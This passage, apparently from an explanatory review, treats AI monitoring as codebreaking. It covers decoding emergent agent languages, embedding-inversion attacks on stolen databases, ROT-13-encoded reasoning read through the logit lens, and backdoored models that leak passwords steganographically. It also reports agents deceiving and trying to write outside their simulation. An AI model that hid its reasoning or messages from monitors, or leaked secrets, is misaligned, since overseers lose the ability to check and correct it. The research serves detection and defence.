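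Not knowing the architecture is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Shen and colleagues guess the width of a layer, starting from 1, and use that guess to try to extract the next layer. If they guess 22 for a layer of 20 neurons, the weights they recover for the next layer end in exactly two zeros, one for each extra neuron. In one of their tests, the signal they used to detect these zeros dropped by about seven orders of magnitude once the guess exceeded the true width. They recovered the correct architecture for every network they tested, although all of these were plain, fully connected ReLU networks.

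Extraction gives the analyst a working copy of the encoder, with all its weights, but doesn't explain what the weights do, as the clock-addition network showed.

Differential computation analysis might help with that next step, because it tests guesses about what a program computes internally. For the addition network, an analyst who suspected angles could calculate cos(2πka/p) for every whole number k and check which values correlate with the recorded activations, guessing k instead of a key byte. Bos and colleagues could list all 256 possible key bytes, but nobody has a complete list of the quantities a network might have learned to compute, so the analyst would have to think of angles first.

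## Agent languages and vector messages without a codebook

In *emergent communication*, networks learn to cooperate by sending each other messages in a code that nobody designed and that has no dictionary. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) defines the field by the networks' lack of earlier training, which forces them to invent a language to complete a task. Their codes have no key and training doesn't reward secrecy, but the codes are hard to read because the networks had no reason to use words or categories that people would recognize.

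### Matching messages by the beliefs they cause

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) named such messages *neuralese* in *Translating Neuralese*. In one of their games, two simulated cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. At every step, each car's network sends the other car a list of 64 numbers. A person looking at the numbers can't tell whether the cars are sending their exact coordinates or only signaling when they enter the intersection.

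Andreas and colleagues had examples of networks playing with networks and of people playing with people, but no messages paired with English phrases. Translating each message as the phrase people use most often in the situations where the network sends it fails when people have a favorite filler, such as "not sure", because the filler becomes the translation of almost everything.

They defined a message's meaning as the belief it gives a listener. Let xₐ be the speaker's situation, which the listener can't see, and x_b the listener's own. By Bayes' rule, a listener who receives the message z should believe in each possible xₐ in proportion to

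p(z | xₐ) · p(xₐ, x_b).

The best translation of a message is the phrase that leads to the belief most similar to the one the message produces. They measured similarity with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical beliefs and grows as the beliefs differ more, and averaged it over the contexts in which the message occurs.

For example, suppose a network sends a certain message 80% of the time when its car is in the intersection and 20% of the time when it is not. If the two situations are equally likely, the message makes a listener 80% sure that the car is in the intersection. People playing the same game use three phrases:

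| Phrase | Use in the intersection | Use outside it | Resulting belief that the car is in it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK" | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.193 |
| "crossing" | 30% | 10% | 75% | 0.007 |
| "waiting" | 10% | 30% | 25% | 0.666 |

"OK" is the most common phrase in these situations, but it leaves the listener no wiser. Belief matching picks "crossing".

Andreas and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward a rational listener can lose by using such a translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is at most D, the expected reward falls by at most √(2D). For "crossing", this limit is 0.12. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is no longer useful because it is 1, the largest loss possible.

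They could instead have chosen the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, but such a phrase can be false. Suppose a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match a hidden shape, and its language has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The shape is a large hexagon. "Many" is true, but it also fits a small shape. The only shape that "few" fits is large, so the listener pulls the right lever on hearing "few", even though the word is false. A translator trained purely for teamwork would therefore learn to say "few", although an analyst who wants to know what a network is communicating needs "many".

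The main test asked a listener which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing gives 50%. The listener was a statistical model of human players, which agreed with real people 77% to 83% of the time. Andreas and colleagues give the scores for the first two games in their slides:

| Game | Network to network | Person to listener model | Network to listener model, most frequent phrase | Network to listener model, belief matching |
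|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colors | 100% | 83% | 72% | 86% |
| Describing birds | 95% | 77% | 57% | 75% |
| Driving | 85% | 77% | 45% | 57% |

With colors, the translated messages were more useful than people's own descriptions. One message was translated as "magenta, hot, rose". In the driving game, belief matching was barely better than guessing. The agents may have been communicating something the human players had no phrase for, or the roughly 300 human training games may have been too few. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The method always returns the closest phrase, however bad the match, so an analyst should report the divergence along with the translation.

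A codebreaker would call this a known-plaintext attack, because the analysts knew the situation behind every message and lacked only the human words for it. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) count the 2017 work among those that used paired data, while Andreas and colleagues write that they had none. Both descriptions are defensible, since no message came with a phrase, but the game's situations connected messages to phrases.

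### Decoding from messages alone

A ciphertext-only attack has no such connection, but it can still work if the plaintext has a known structure that the encoding preserves. People solve newspaper cryptograms this way, because replacing each letter with a fixed substitute preserves the patterns of how often letters occur and which ones appear together.

Distances between vectors can play the role of letter frequencies. Suppose an analyst finds three clusters of coded messages at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other, and three topics whose known vectors lie at the same distances. Only one of the six ways to pair clusters with topics matches the distances. If all the distances were 4, all six would fit equally well, and more messages of the same kind would not help. The attack therefore needs the messages and topics to share a structure irregular enough to allow only one match.

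Levy and colleagues tried this on a language that two networks had developed for a picture game. The sender was given a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receiver had to pick the photograph out of ten. Trained pairs succeeded 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the wrong photographs were.

The translator had the messages and a separate collection of English photo captions, with no indication of which belonged together. It started as a network trained on English, then learned to restore damaged messages and captions. Its training also included round trips, in which it translated a message into English and then tried to recover the message from that English. A round trip doesn't prove that a translation is right, since a translator that always swapped "giraffe" and "bus" would still recover the original message. Only wider patterns, such as which things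 tend to appear together, can rule out such a swap.

The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference captions on a scale from 0 to 100. The agents' messages scored between 6.1 and 9.2, and messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. Chinese captions translated by the same method scored 5.7, so the method gave low scores for a human language too, though the researchers had far fewer Chinese captions than agent messages. On a separate measure of how well a text fits its photograph, the best translations scored 0.19, untrained agents 0.15 and real captions 0.29, so the best translations covered less than a third of the distance between untrained agents and real captions.

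These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Captions of everyday photographs resemble each other, so a translator can get some overlap by producing a typical caption. A stricter baseline, like Abadi and Andersen's Blind Eve, would score each translation against captions of a different photograph. The translator also added things that weren't there, such as a mouse at the end of an otherwise reasonable description. The captions described the same collection of photographs the agents had seen, so the analysts knew the subject matter unusually well.

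Two other findings limit what an analyst can hope to learn. Between 93% and 99% of test messages had already occurred in training, which suggests that the agents mostly reused a fixed set of labels rather than composing new descriptions. Pairs of agents trained from different random starts also seemed to develop different languages, since the messages that translated well differed from pair to pair. A dictionary for one pair is therefore unlikely to help with another.

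### Translating one model's embeddings into another's

The most successful attack of this type is on *text embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that a network called an encoder computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so companies store embeddings in databases to search documents by meaning. Two encoders usually give the same text completely different numbers.

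Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, consider an attacker who has stolen such a database but can't run the encoder that produced its vectors. The attacker has a different encoder and knows only that the documents are English text. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate the stolen vectors into the second encoder's space. It assumes that encoders trained for the same purpose arrange meanings in nearly the same way, whatever their architecture and training data.

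Training has three main requirements:

- Discriminators, as in CycleGAN, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated there and back should return to its starting point, which is again CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss.
- The similarities between pairs of vectors should survive translation, as the distances did in the example with three clusters.

All parts of the method matter. For one pair of encoders, the complete method ranked the right vector first among 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. It never did so without the round trip, or without the rule about similarities.

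Some of the reported successes prove little. Three of the encoders had grown out of the same base network, and their vectors were so similar that attackers could match at least 99% of them without any translation. Between encoders with different base networks, matching without translation gave 0%, and vec2vec gave these results:

| Texts | Candidates | Right match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
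| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from an encoder trained on images as well as text | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is strong evidence that the encoders share a structure, because the method had no matched texts to learn from. But training is unreliable. For unrelated encoders, only three of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in a fixed training time. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A real attacker, who doesn't know the right answers, would have to recognize a good run some other way, perhaps by checking whether the decoded text makes sense. The method also needs a lot of data. It ranked the right match first 1% of the time with 10,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, and 81% of the time with 50,000.

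Jha and colleagues trained every translator on a million general texts from each encoder before applying it to medical records. Somebody who had stolen a hospital's database would have only the records' vectors from that encoder, so the attack might well do worse.

Translated vectors are still not text, so the researchers fed them to an existing program that guesses a text from its embedding. For the best pair of encoders, the guesses leaked information about 80% of a set of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. The standard was low, because a language model was used to check only whether each guess leaked any information at all. For example, the guess for an email to John about "trades for 3/1/02" mentioned future transactions and "John G".

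Linear translation may be enough, since *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations. If the relation between two encoders were exactly linear, an attacker who knew both encoders' vectors for the same texts could solve for it, as with the three-bit code from the background section. For vectors of 768 numbers, that would take 769 texts, whereas vec2vec, which works without such pairs, needs tens of thousands of vectors.

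### What known pairs add

Attackers who can run the encoder can recover far more. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a system called vec2text on texts and their embeddings. This is a chosen-plaintext attack because the attacker chooses the texts. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million short documents with OpenAI's encoder cost only $35 at 2023 prices.

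One network makes a first guess at the text, and a second, the corrector, repeatedly revises it. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes how, in each round, the attacker embeds the current guess, subtracts that embedding from the target embedding, and gives the corrector the difference, both embeddings and the words of the guess. Suppose the hidden text is "the meeting is on Tuesday" and the guess is "the meeting is on Monday". The two embeddings will be close but not equal, and the corrector has learned from millions of examples what kind of change to make in response to such a difference.

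After one correction, vec2text recovered none of the 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of one). In the best setting, which used many corrections, it recovered 92% of them exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). Correcting guesses this way would not work against a good cipher, because a guess with one wrong letter produces a ciphertext as unrelated to the target as any other wrong guess does. An embedding must place similar texts close together to be useful for search, so the attacker can tell whether each wrong guess was nearly right.

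Vec2text needs separate training for each encoder, so Jha and colleagues used a more general program for the Enron emails. The difference between 92% exact recovery with access to the encoder and a line about "John G" without it fairly indicates how much that access helps, although the two tests used different texts and standards.

### Slang in simulated towns

Agents built on large language models coin words even though they already know English and have no need to invent a language. The company Emergence AI runs simulated towns where such agents live for long periods. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of agents last minutes or hours and so miss behavior that develops over weeks.

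In September 2026, Emergence reported on the language in eight populations of agents. Fernández de Lis's newspaper article *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (2026) describes ten models living together for 16 days and reports that up to half of the messages in some worlds were indecipherable. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) gives the same figure.

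The known vocabulary looks like jargon. Baronchelli, who has studied such conventions for two decades, explains two of the expressions in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, and "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you. The agents used the second expression more than 5,000 times, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's report of September 15.

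With this short glossary, an outsider can read some of the strange messages. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes an agent writing about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase presumably means that the paper went through three independent reviews and improved after each.

A code is secret only if someone is kept from reading it. Nothing in these accounts shows that the agents invented expressions to avoid being understood, although Fernández de Lis's headline describes a language invented to keep humans out. Baronchelli notes that nobody instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. The article also mentions episodes of deliberate deception, but these don't establish that the agents used a secret code, because agents can deceive in plain English.

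The distinction matters in practice because the message log can usually serve as a codebook for jargon. Baronchelli describes how one agent introduced an expression, others adopted it, and before long they used it without explanation. An analyst with the complete log can go back to a term's first uses, where its meaning should be clearest. A reader who starts on the last day will find much of the log unintelligible. The figure of up to half therefore depends on how much of the history the readers knew.

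*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked new names through 2.6 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Those that spread through a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, as one would expect of workplace slang. However, a burst of new names also followed when a town's agents tried to write outside their simulation. An analyst monitoring such agents might treat a sudden rise in new names as a reason to look more closely, though the agents may simply have had new things to talk about.

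In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions, as the agents in the picture game had. Downes also reports that agents used less slang when models from different companies took part. One possible reason is that copies of the same model easily interpret each other's metaphors. Researchers could test this in controlled settings such as GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' languages evolve, introduced in Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026).

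### Astra and reasoning without words

All the codes above leave a record, whether of symbols, numbers or odd English. A model that reasons in vectors need not leave any.

Most current language models work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. An ordinary transformer needs this text because it has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token. Later layers can use what earlier ones computed, but a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as written text. People who monitor models read this text for signs of misbehavior. "Neuralese" now usually means reasoning that stays in vectors instead of being written out.

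On September 1, 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built its Astra model with *recurrent depth*. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same layers several times, passing vectors from one loop to the next. With 40 layers and three loops, for example, it performs 120 layers' worth of computation per token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this technique lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down.

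Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, so it is not fully a neuralese model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt nevertheless said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Part of the concern is that a company that accepts a little hidden reasoning for better performance may later accept more.

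OpenAI's measurements are better evidence than the architecture reports. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation, which states that monitors reading chains of thought would be less likely to catch undesirable behavior in Astra than in older models. Astra could also do more without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI added that it would lose confidence in its current monitoring if the trend continued, and later said it was investing "significant resources" in the problem. None of this shows that recurrence caused the change. When Eadicicco asked why Astra was harder to monitor, OpenAI referred to its documentation and a blog post by Pachocki.

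Ciphered writing, the subject of the next section, gives an analyst a ciphertext. But if a model reasons in vectors, a log of its outputs contains only the question, the answer and any text it wrote in between, so the analyst has no message to which frequency counts or known pairs can be applied. The analyst can still vary the questions and compare the answers, but this tests the model's overall behavior and doesn't reveal the steps of any particular piece of reasoning.

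Reading those steps requires the activations. Anyone who has the weights can usually regenerate the activations by running the model again on the logged text, and can then treat each vector as an intercepted message. Andreas and colleagues similarly observed in 2017 that any network with an encoder and a decoder can be seen as a speaker and a listener. In a looped transformer, one loop could be the speaker and the next the listener. Their method would still need phrases that people use in the same situations, which may not exist for a step in the middle of a long calculation. Other tools, such as natural language autoencoders, are meant to describe activations without such phrases. All of these tools need access to the model's internals. Astra's weights are not public, so outside investigators depend on OpenAI for that access.

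## Language models that write in code

A model's written reasoning is of little use to a monitor if the model writes it in code. Such a code could arise unplanned, for example if training that rewards only correct answers favors a compressed or private notation. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) cites a report that GPT-5's reasoning contained words such as "marinade" for no clear reason.

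To study encoded reasoning in a case where they knew the answer, Fang and Marks trained a model to reason in ROT-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Albany" becomes "Nyonal", and a second shift of 13 restores it. This is Caesar's cipher with a different shift, so anyone can break it by trying the 25 possible shifts. Fang and Marks instead tested whether an analyst who did not know the code could recover the reasoning from the model's activations.

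### Training a model to reason in ROT-13

Fang and Marks needed a model with public weights, but none they tried could reason legibly in ROT-13 on request, even for a simple question about the capital of Hawaii. They therefore fine-tuned, or further trained, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model with 70 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected its ordinary responses to users' prompts, converted only the reasoning into ROT-13, and trained the model on the resulting 85,500 examples. Afterwards it reasoned in ROT-13 and still answered in English.

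The model correctly answered 72% of 50 test questions that each require two intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, for example, it has to identify Sally Ride and then California. Its encoded reasoning included the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

These percentages are rough, because at least eight of the 50 answers in the key are wrong. The key twice lists Albany for Elizabeth Blackwell, who was born in England, and Salem, Oregon, for Ken Kesey, who was born in Colorado. The errors don't affect the decoding results, because Fang and Marks compared each decoded text with what the model had written, true or not.

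### English words in the middle layers

The main tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. A word in ROT-13 usually takes several tokens, because the model's vocabulary has few tokens suited to such strings. When the model is halfway through writing "Nyonal" (ROT-13 for "Albany"), its last layer has to produce the next token of the encoded word. When Fang and Marks applied the lens to an earlier layer at that point, it often gave "Albany".

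For every word in the encoded reasoning, the researchers measured the probability the lens gave to the correct English translation. The average peaked near layer 58 of the model's 80 and then fell. The model apparently represents the English word first and converts it into code in roughly the last quarter of its layers.

Some of the printed readings seem to show this conversion in progress. At layer 60, the lens produced "should hy q" at one point and "yes r nu" at another. In ROT-13, "should" becomes "fubhyq", which ends in "hyq". The model's word in the second case was "Yeah", whose ROT-13 form, "Lrnu", ends in "rnu". Each reading therefore contains an English word followed by the last letters of the encoded word. The second also shows that the lens can return a word with the right meaning that is not the word the model wrote.

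Fang and Marks confirmed the overlap with English in another way. They recorded the model's activations for a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English and subtracted its activations for random words, which gave a direction in activation space that represented Ride. During encoded reasoning, the activations aligned most strongly with this direction when the text was about her, most clearly around layer 20. The name served as what codebreakers call a *crib*, a guessed piece of plaintext. An ordinary crib helps only if the analyst can work out where and how it might appear in the ciphertext. With this method, the analyst still has to guess the topic but doesn't need to know how the code would spell it.

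### From fragments to prose

A list of single words is hard to read, so Fang and Marks automated the rest of the decoding:

1. Run the model on a question and save its activations while it writes the encoded reasoning.
2. Apply the logit lens to layer 58, take the top-scoring word at each position, and drop repeated words.
3. Delete words whose scores fall below a threshold.
4. Ask a small language model, Llama-8B, to treat the result as a corrupted transcript and reconstruct the original paragraph.
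5. Ask a larger model, Llama-70B, to grade the reconstruction from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning.

One question asked for the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. The model identified Theodore Roosevelt, recalled that he was born in New York City, and answered Albany. Part of one sentence from its reasoning looked like this at different stages:

| Stage | Text |
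|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | arrq gb svaq bhg jurer Gurbqber Ebbfriryg jnf obea |
| The same words in English | need to find out where Theodore Roosevelt was born |
| Lens at layer 40 | need needs information know … birth where … velt Rough born |
| Lens at layer 60 | need q find q out where TR Theodore ed ore Roosevelt TR was born |
| Lens at layer 58, low scores deleted | need find out where Roosevelt was born |

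Even at layer 40, the topic is partly recognizable. "Rough" probably comes from the Rough Riders, the cavalry regiment Roosevelt led. By layer 58 the reading is nearly complete, but some details are missing. The filtered transcript has "190" where the model wrote 1905, because the year spans two tokens and the second was lost. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so anyone could have read the year directly from the encoded text.

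The grader scored the readings from layer 58 much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging nine neighboring layers hardly helped, but deleting low-scoring words helped significantly. As one baseline, Fang and Marks had the grader compare the reasoning for two different questions. This baseline is demanding because all the questions have a similar form and even mismatched transcripts share many phrases. The other baseline was the grade for the raw ROT-13 text, which is harder to interpret because a grader of that size may be able to read some ROT-13 itself.

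Fang and Marks call the pipeline fully unsupervised, but they chose layer 58 by checking which layer agreed best with the known translations. An analyst facing an unknown code would need another way to choose, such as picking the layer that yields the most coherent English. This may not be much of an obstacle, because averaging over nearby layers worked about as well as using layer 58 alone.

### The wrong Secretary of State

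Another question was about the US Secretary of State in 2009. The model's written reasoning named Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama, and mentioned no one else. The lens also found Clinton and Obama, but it repeatedly returned the fragment "Cond". Llama-8B expanded this into Condoleezza Rice and wrote that she held the post under George W. Bush in 2009, but later in the same paragraph it wrote that Clinton held it.

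Condoleezza Rice was Secretary of State until January 2009, so she is a plausible wrong answer to this question. The lens may have picked up a candidate answer that the model represented internally but did not write. If so, the lens read the model correctly, but the grader would penalize "Cond" because it compares only texts. "Cond" may instead be a stray association with the words "Secretary of State". An analyst could test this by suppressing the corresponding direction in the activations and checking whether the model's reasoning changes.

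Llama-8B also added details that had no basis in the activations. In its version of the reasoning about Sally Ride, it gave her birth year as 1951, which appeared in neither the model's text nor the lens reading. It also said she was born in Sacramento, although the model had written only that she came from California and that Sacramento was the state's capital. Fluent prose is the least reliable part of this pipeline, so the word list is a better source for checking whether a model mentioned a particular name.

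### Did the training keep the internals English?

Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have favored this result. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a limited correction to each weight matrix. Their rank-8 correction to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. The training texts were the model's own English reasoning with the letters shifted, so the model could fit them by reasoning as before and converting each word at the end. Training also left the output layer unchanged, and the logit lens depends on how well that layer matches the activations.

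The experiment is therefore close to a best case for the lens. However, the training method may not be the only reason English appears in the middle layers. Fang and Marks cite earlier work which found that the middle layers of multilingual models represented whatever language they were processing in terms close to the dominant language of their training data.

A code that develops through reinforcement learning could be quite different, because the model has no English original to translate. It practices on problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. One symbol might come to stand for a whole step in an argument, or for a distinction that English has no word for. The lens can return only entries from the model's vocabulary, so it would give the nearest word, or noise. Fang and Marks recommend testing models trained this way. Until someone does, their result shows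 that the lens can read a code the model adds on top of English reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning that was never in English.

### What the classical attack needs

An analyst who has only the encoded text can decode ROT-13 more accurately than the pipeline did. One correctly guessed word is enough to find the shift. The most common three-letter word in a long passage will probably be "gur", and if it stands for "the", then t, h and e have become g, u and r, each a shift of 13 places. The analyst can then decode everything exactly, including the typos.

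The model could have used any of the 26! possible alphabets. Knowing three letters would then not reveal the rest, but the model's writing habits would still help an attacker. Its decoded reasoning about Roosevelt, Clinton and Ride begins each time with "Okay, so I need to figure out the capital of the state", in a sentence that ends with "was born". Those words contain 20 of the 26 letters. An analyst who recognized them could work out j, m, q, v, x and z from words missing only one letter. A program that solves newspaper cryptograms, such as the ALICE network, could work from the encoded text alone.

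Models also seem to reason best in the codes that are easiest to break. Guo found in *All Code, No Thought* that accuracy could drop significantly when models reasoned in ciphered text, even if they could translate the same cipher into English accurately. The strongest models tested reasoned well in ROT-13 but struggled with ciphers that were less common in their training text, and further training on examples improved their ability only slowly. Guo concludes that ciphered reasoning may be an ineffective way for current models to evade monitoring. This is reassuring about ciphers that someone asks a model to use, but it is weaker evidence about a notation that develops during training, because the model would have practiced reasoning in it throughout.

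### General-purpose models and old ciphers

By autumn 2026, an analyst no longer needed specialist skills for much of this work. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a coded letter from 1809. The model solved it in six hours. Napoleon's stepson Eugène had written the letter to Marshal Marmont on the Adriatic coast. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told the news agency AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

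At least two of that season's solutions were known-plaintext attacks. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how Astra read a message sent with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The user had asked only whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a website. Astra picked the most promising one and guessed that it contained the place name ROSENOW twice in a row. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the Bombe, the device that wartime codebreakers used to test such guesses, or cribs. It found the key by searching with these programs. In a comment below the post, the Enigma researcher Frode Weierud reports that someone used Claude Opus 5 to break a 63-letter message, with a common signature as the crib.

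Church argued that a wrong key had practically no chance of producing coherent, historically consistent text. How far this holds depends on the length of the text and the number of possible keys. Claude Shannon's rule of thumb estimates the length needed by dividing the size of the key in bits by the number of bits per letter that are predictable from the patterns of the language. Choosing one of 26! alphabets takes about 88 bits, and roughly 3.2 bits of each English letter are predictable, so after about 28 letters, usually only one alphabet gives a sensible text.

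More elaborate ciphers take more text to break. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War whose writer used up to eight symbols for E. E makes up about one letter in six in German, so if the eight symbols were used equally, each would make up only about 2% of the text and would no longer stand out. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because too little related material exists. The evaluation company Vals AI tried to avoid a related problem when it set Claude Fable 5.1 to work on an unsolved cipher, telling it to avoid any that could support many plausible answers.

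When a coded text is too short to solve by analysis, a longer sample of the same cipher can help if its decoded version is known. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes a coded paragraph in a French ambassador's 1574 letter that may have been too short. Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher after finding a 1578 letter from the same ambassador with the decoded text written in the margin.

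### Codes that frequency counts can't solve

Reading activations is worth the trouble when the encoded text contains too little evidence to break the code. Suppose a model replaces each of 1,000 common words with another word, following an arbitrary list. There are 1,000! such lists, so specifying one takes about 8,500 bits. If context makes about 4 bits of each word predictable, Shannon's rule gives a minimum of roughly 2,100 words of encoded text. The reasoning about Roosevelt has about 225 words. An analyst with only that text would find many lists that produced sensible English, and would have almost no evidence for the meaning of a code word that occurs once.

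The logit lens gives a separate reading at every position, so it could decode a word that appears once as easily as one that appears fifty times. It also doesn't matter whether the code replaces letters, words or whole phrases, or whether the replacements change halfway through. However, the model must form something close to the English word before encoding it, and the analyst needs the model's weights. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, which describe an activation in a sentence or more, might help where no single word fits, though their descriptions can be false even when reconstruction succeeds.

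The two kinds of attack also work well together. If the lens gives "capital" while the model writes "pncvgny", the analyst has a probable plaintext-ciphertext pair. Every letter has moved 13 places, which suggests ROT-13. Decoding the complete text with this rule then corrects the lens's errors. For example, "Condoleezza" would be written "Pbaqbyrrmmn", which appears nowhere in the model's reasoning. "Pyvagba", or Clinton, does appear. Fang and Marks' pipeline never returns to the encoded text in this way.

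For an unknown learned code, researchers could build a codebook from pairs of this kind and test it on new text. People without access to the weights could then use it to read the model's logs. If decoding a new transcript with the codebook produced sensible reasoning that led to the model's actual answer, that would be much better evidence than a fluent paraphrase. Such tests would also show which parts of the code the lens had decoded incorrectly.

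### Payloads hidden in ordinary sentences

Text in ROT-13 is conspicuous, but a model can also hide bits in normal-looking text through its choice between equally natural words. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) considers a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers to protect confidential data. Someone has secretly fine-tuned the model so that a password in its prompt leaks through its public replies. The company can inspect the model but does not know how the replies encode the password.

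Looking for unusual word statistics is not enough to detect hidden data. Any fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to choose each word, and the researchers proved that changes of ordinary size can hide a large amount of data. Some forms of steganography are provably undetectable from the text alone. Westphal and colleagues therefore looked for the password inside the model.

The defender puts 1,000 different secrets into prompts, records the model's activations as it replies, and trains probes to recover the secrets. This is a chosen-plaintext attack with white-box access. The defender already knows the secrets and wants to find out whether the model is preparing to transmit them. Each secret is in the prompt, so the activations contain some trace of it even if the model won't transmit it. To account for this, the defender runs the same test on the unmodified model and compares the results.

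A defender who knows the encoding scheme can use 32 small classifiers, each predicting one hidden bit. At the last layer, the classifiers were right 95–100% of the time in most of the modified models, compared with about 60% in unmodified models. The difference was small in earlier layers and grew sharply towards the end, where the model chooses its words. One encoding scheme did not follow this pattern, and the signal was also less clear in Ministral-8B when training adjusted all its weights.

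A defender who doesn't know the scheme can use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients to avoid fitting noise, to predict a list of numbers that represents the whole secret. The researchers scored the prediction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the predicted and actual lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested models that had learned to follow ordinary instructions as well as do the hidden task, as a realistic attacker would want. The similarity was higher than in the unmodified model in every case, and in one case it rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

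A further control tested whether a payload could be detected without being decoded. The researchers XORed the hidden bits with other bits derived from the secret, so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The regression still gave higher similarity than in the unmodified models, except in the fully retrained Ministral-8B. The single-bit classifiers were less reliable and detected only three of eight cases. A defender can therefore sometimes tell that a model handles secrets suspiciously even when its output cannot be decoded.

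Comparison with an unmodified model can produce false alarms. A model trained to work with passwords for legitimate reasons might also represent them more clearly than the original did. A high score is a good reason to investigate a model, but a second comparison, with an honest model trained on similar prompts, would provide stronger evidence.

### Two probes and a uniform set of prompts

In a follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (June 2026) repeated the test on five models with 8 to 14 billion weights. They added a second detector, a small neural network, because it can find relations that a linear regression misses. To limit false alarms, they counted a model as flagged only if the detector's score was above the unmodified model's normal range at every layer examined. The regression missed one model and the neural network missed a different one, so a defender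 using both would have caught all five.

Models that the researchers then trained further against the regression escaped both detectors. Detection worked again for all five models when the researchers replaced their varied test prompts with prompts of the form "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", changing only the task. The scores rose as the share of uniform prompts increased. According to Westphal and colleagues, the secret blends in with the effects of varied wording inside the model, and a fixed template removes most of those effects.

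Defenders can easily use this result to improve their tests, since they choose the prompts. It also means that finding nothing on one set of prompts is weak evidence that a model is honest. Both studies dealt with one general type of leak, and nobody yet knows whether uniform prompts would expose a model trained against those prompts too.

### Messages that decoders miss or correct

Researchers often test for hidden messages by asking another model to decode a text. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* how unreliable this test is. They asked three commercial models to hide short messages in 7,200 ordinary replies and then decode their own texts. They also ran a fixed program that was given each message and checked whether any of a list of procedures could reconstruct it from the text.

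The program found 168 messages that the decoding models had missed. It also found 706 texts that carried the message in a pattern nobody had prescribed, such as the lengths of the words or their initial letters. The researchers had added the procedures for these patterns after examining some of the texts, which raises the risk of false matches. To check for this, they ran the procedures on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and got no matches.

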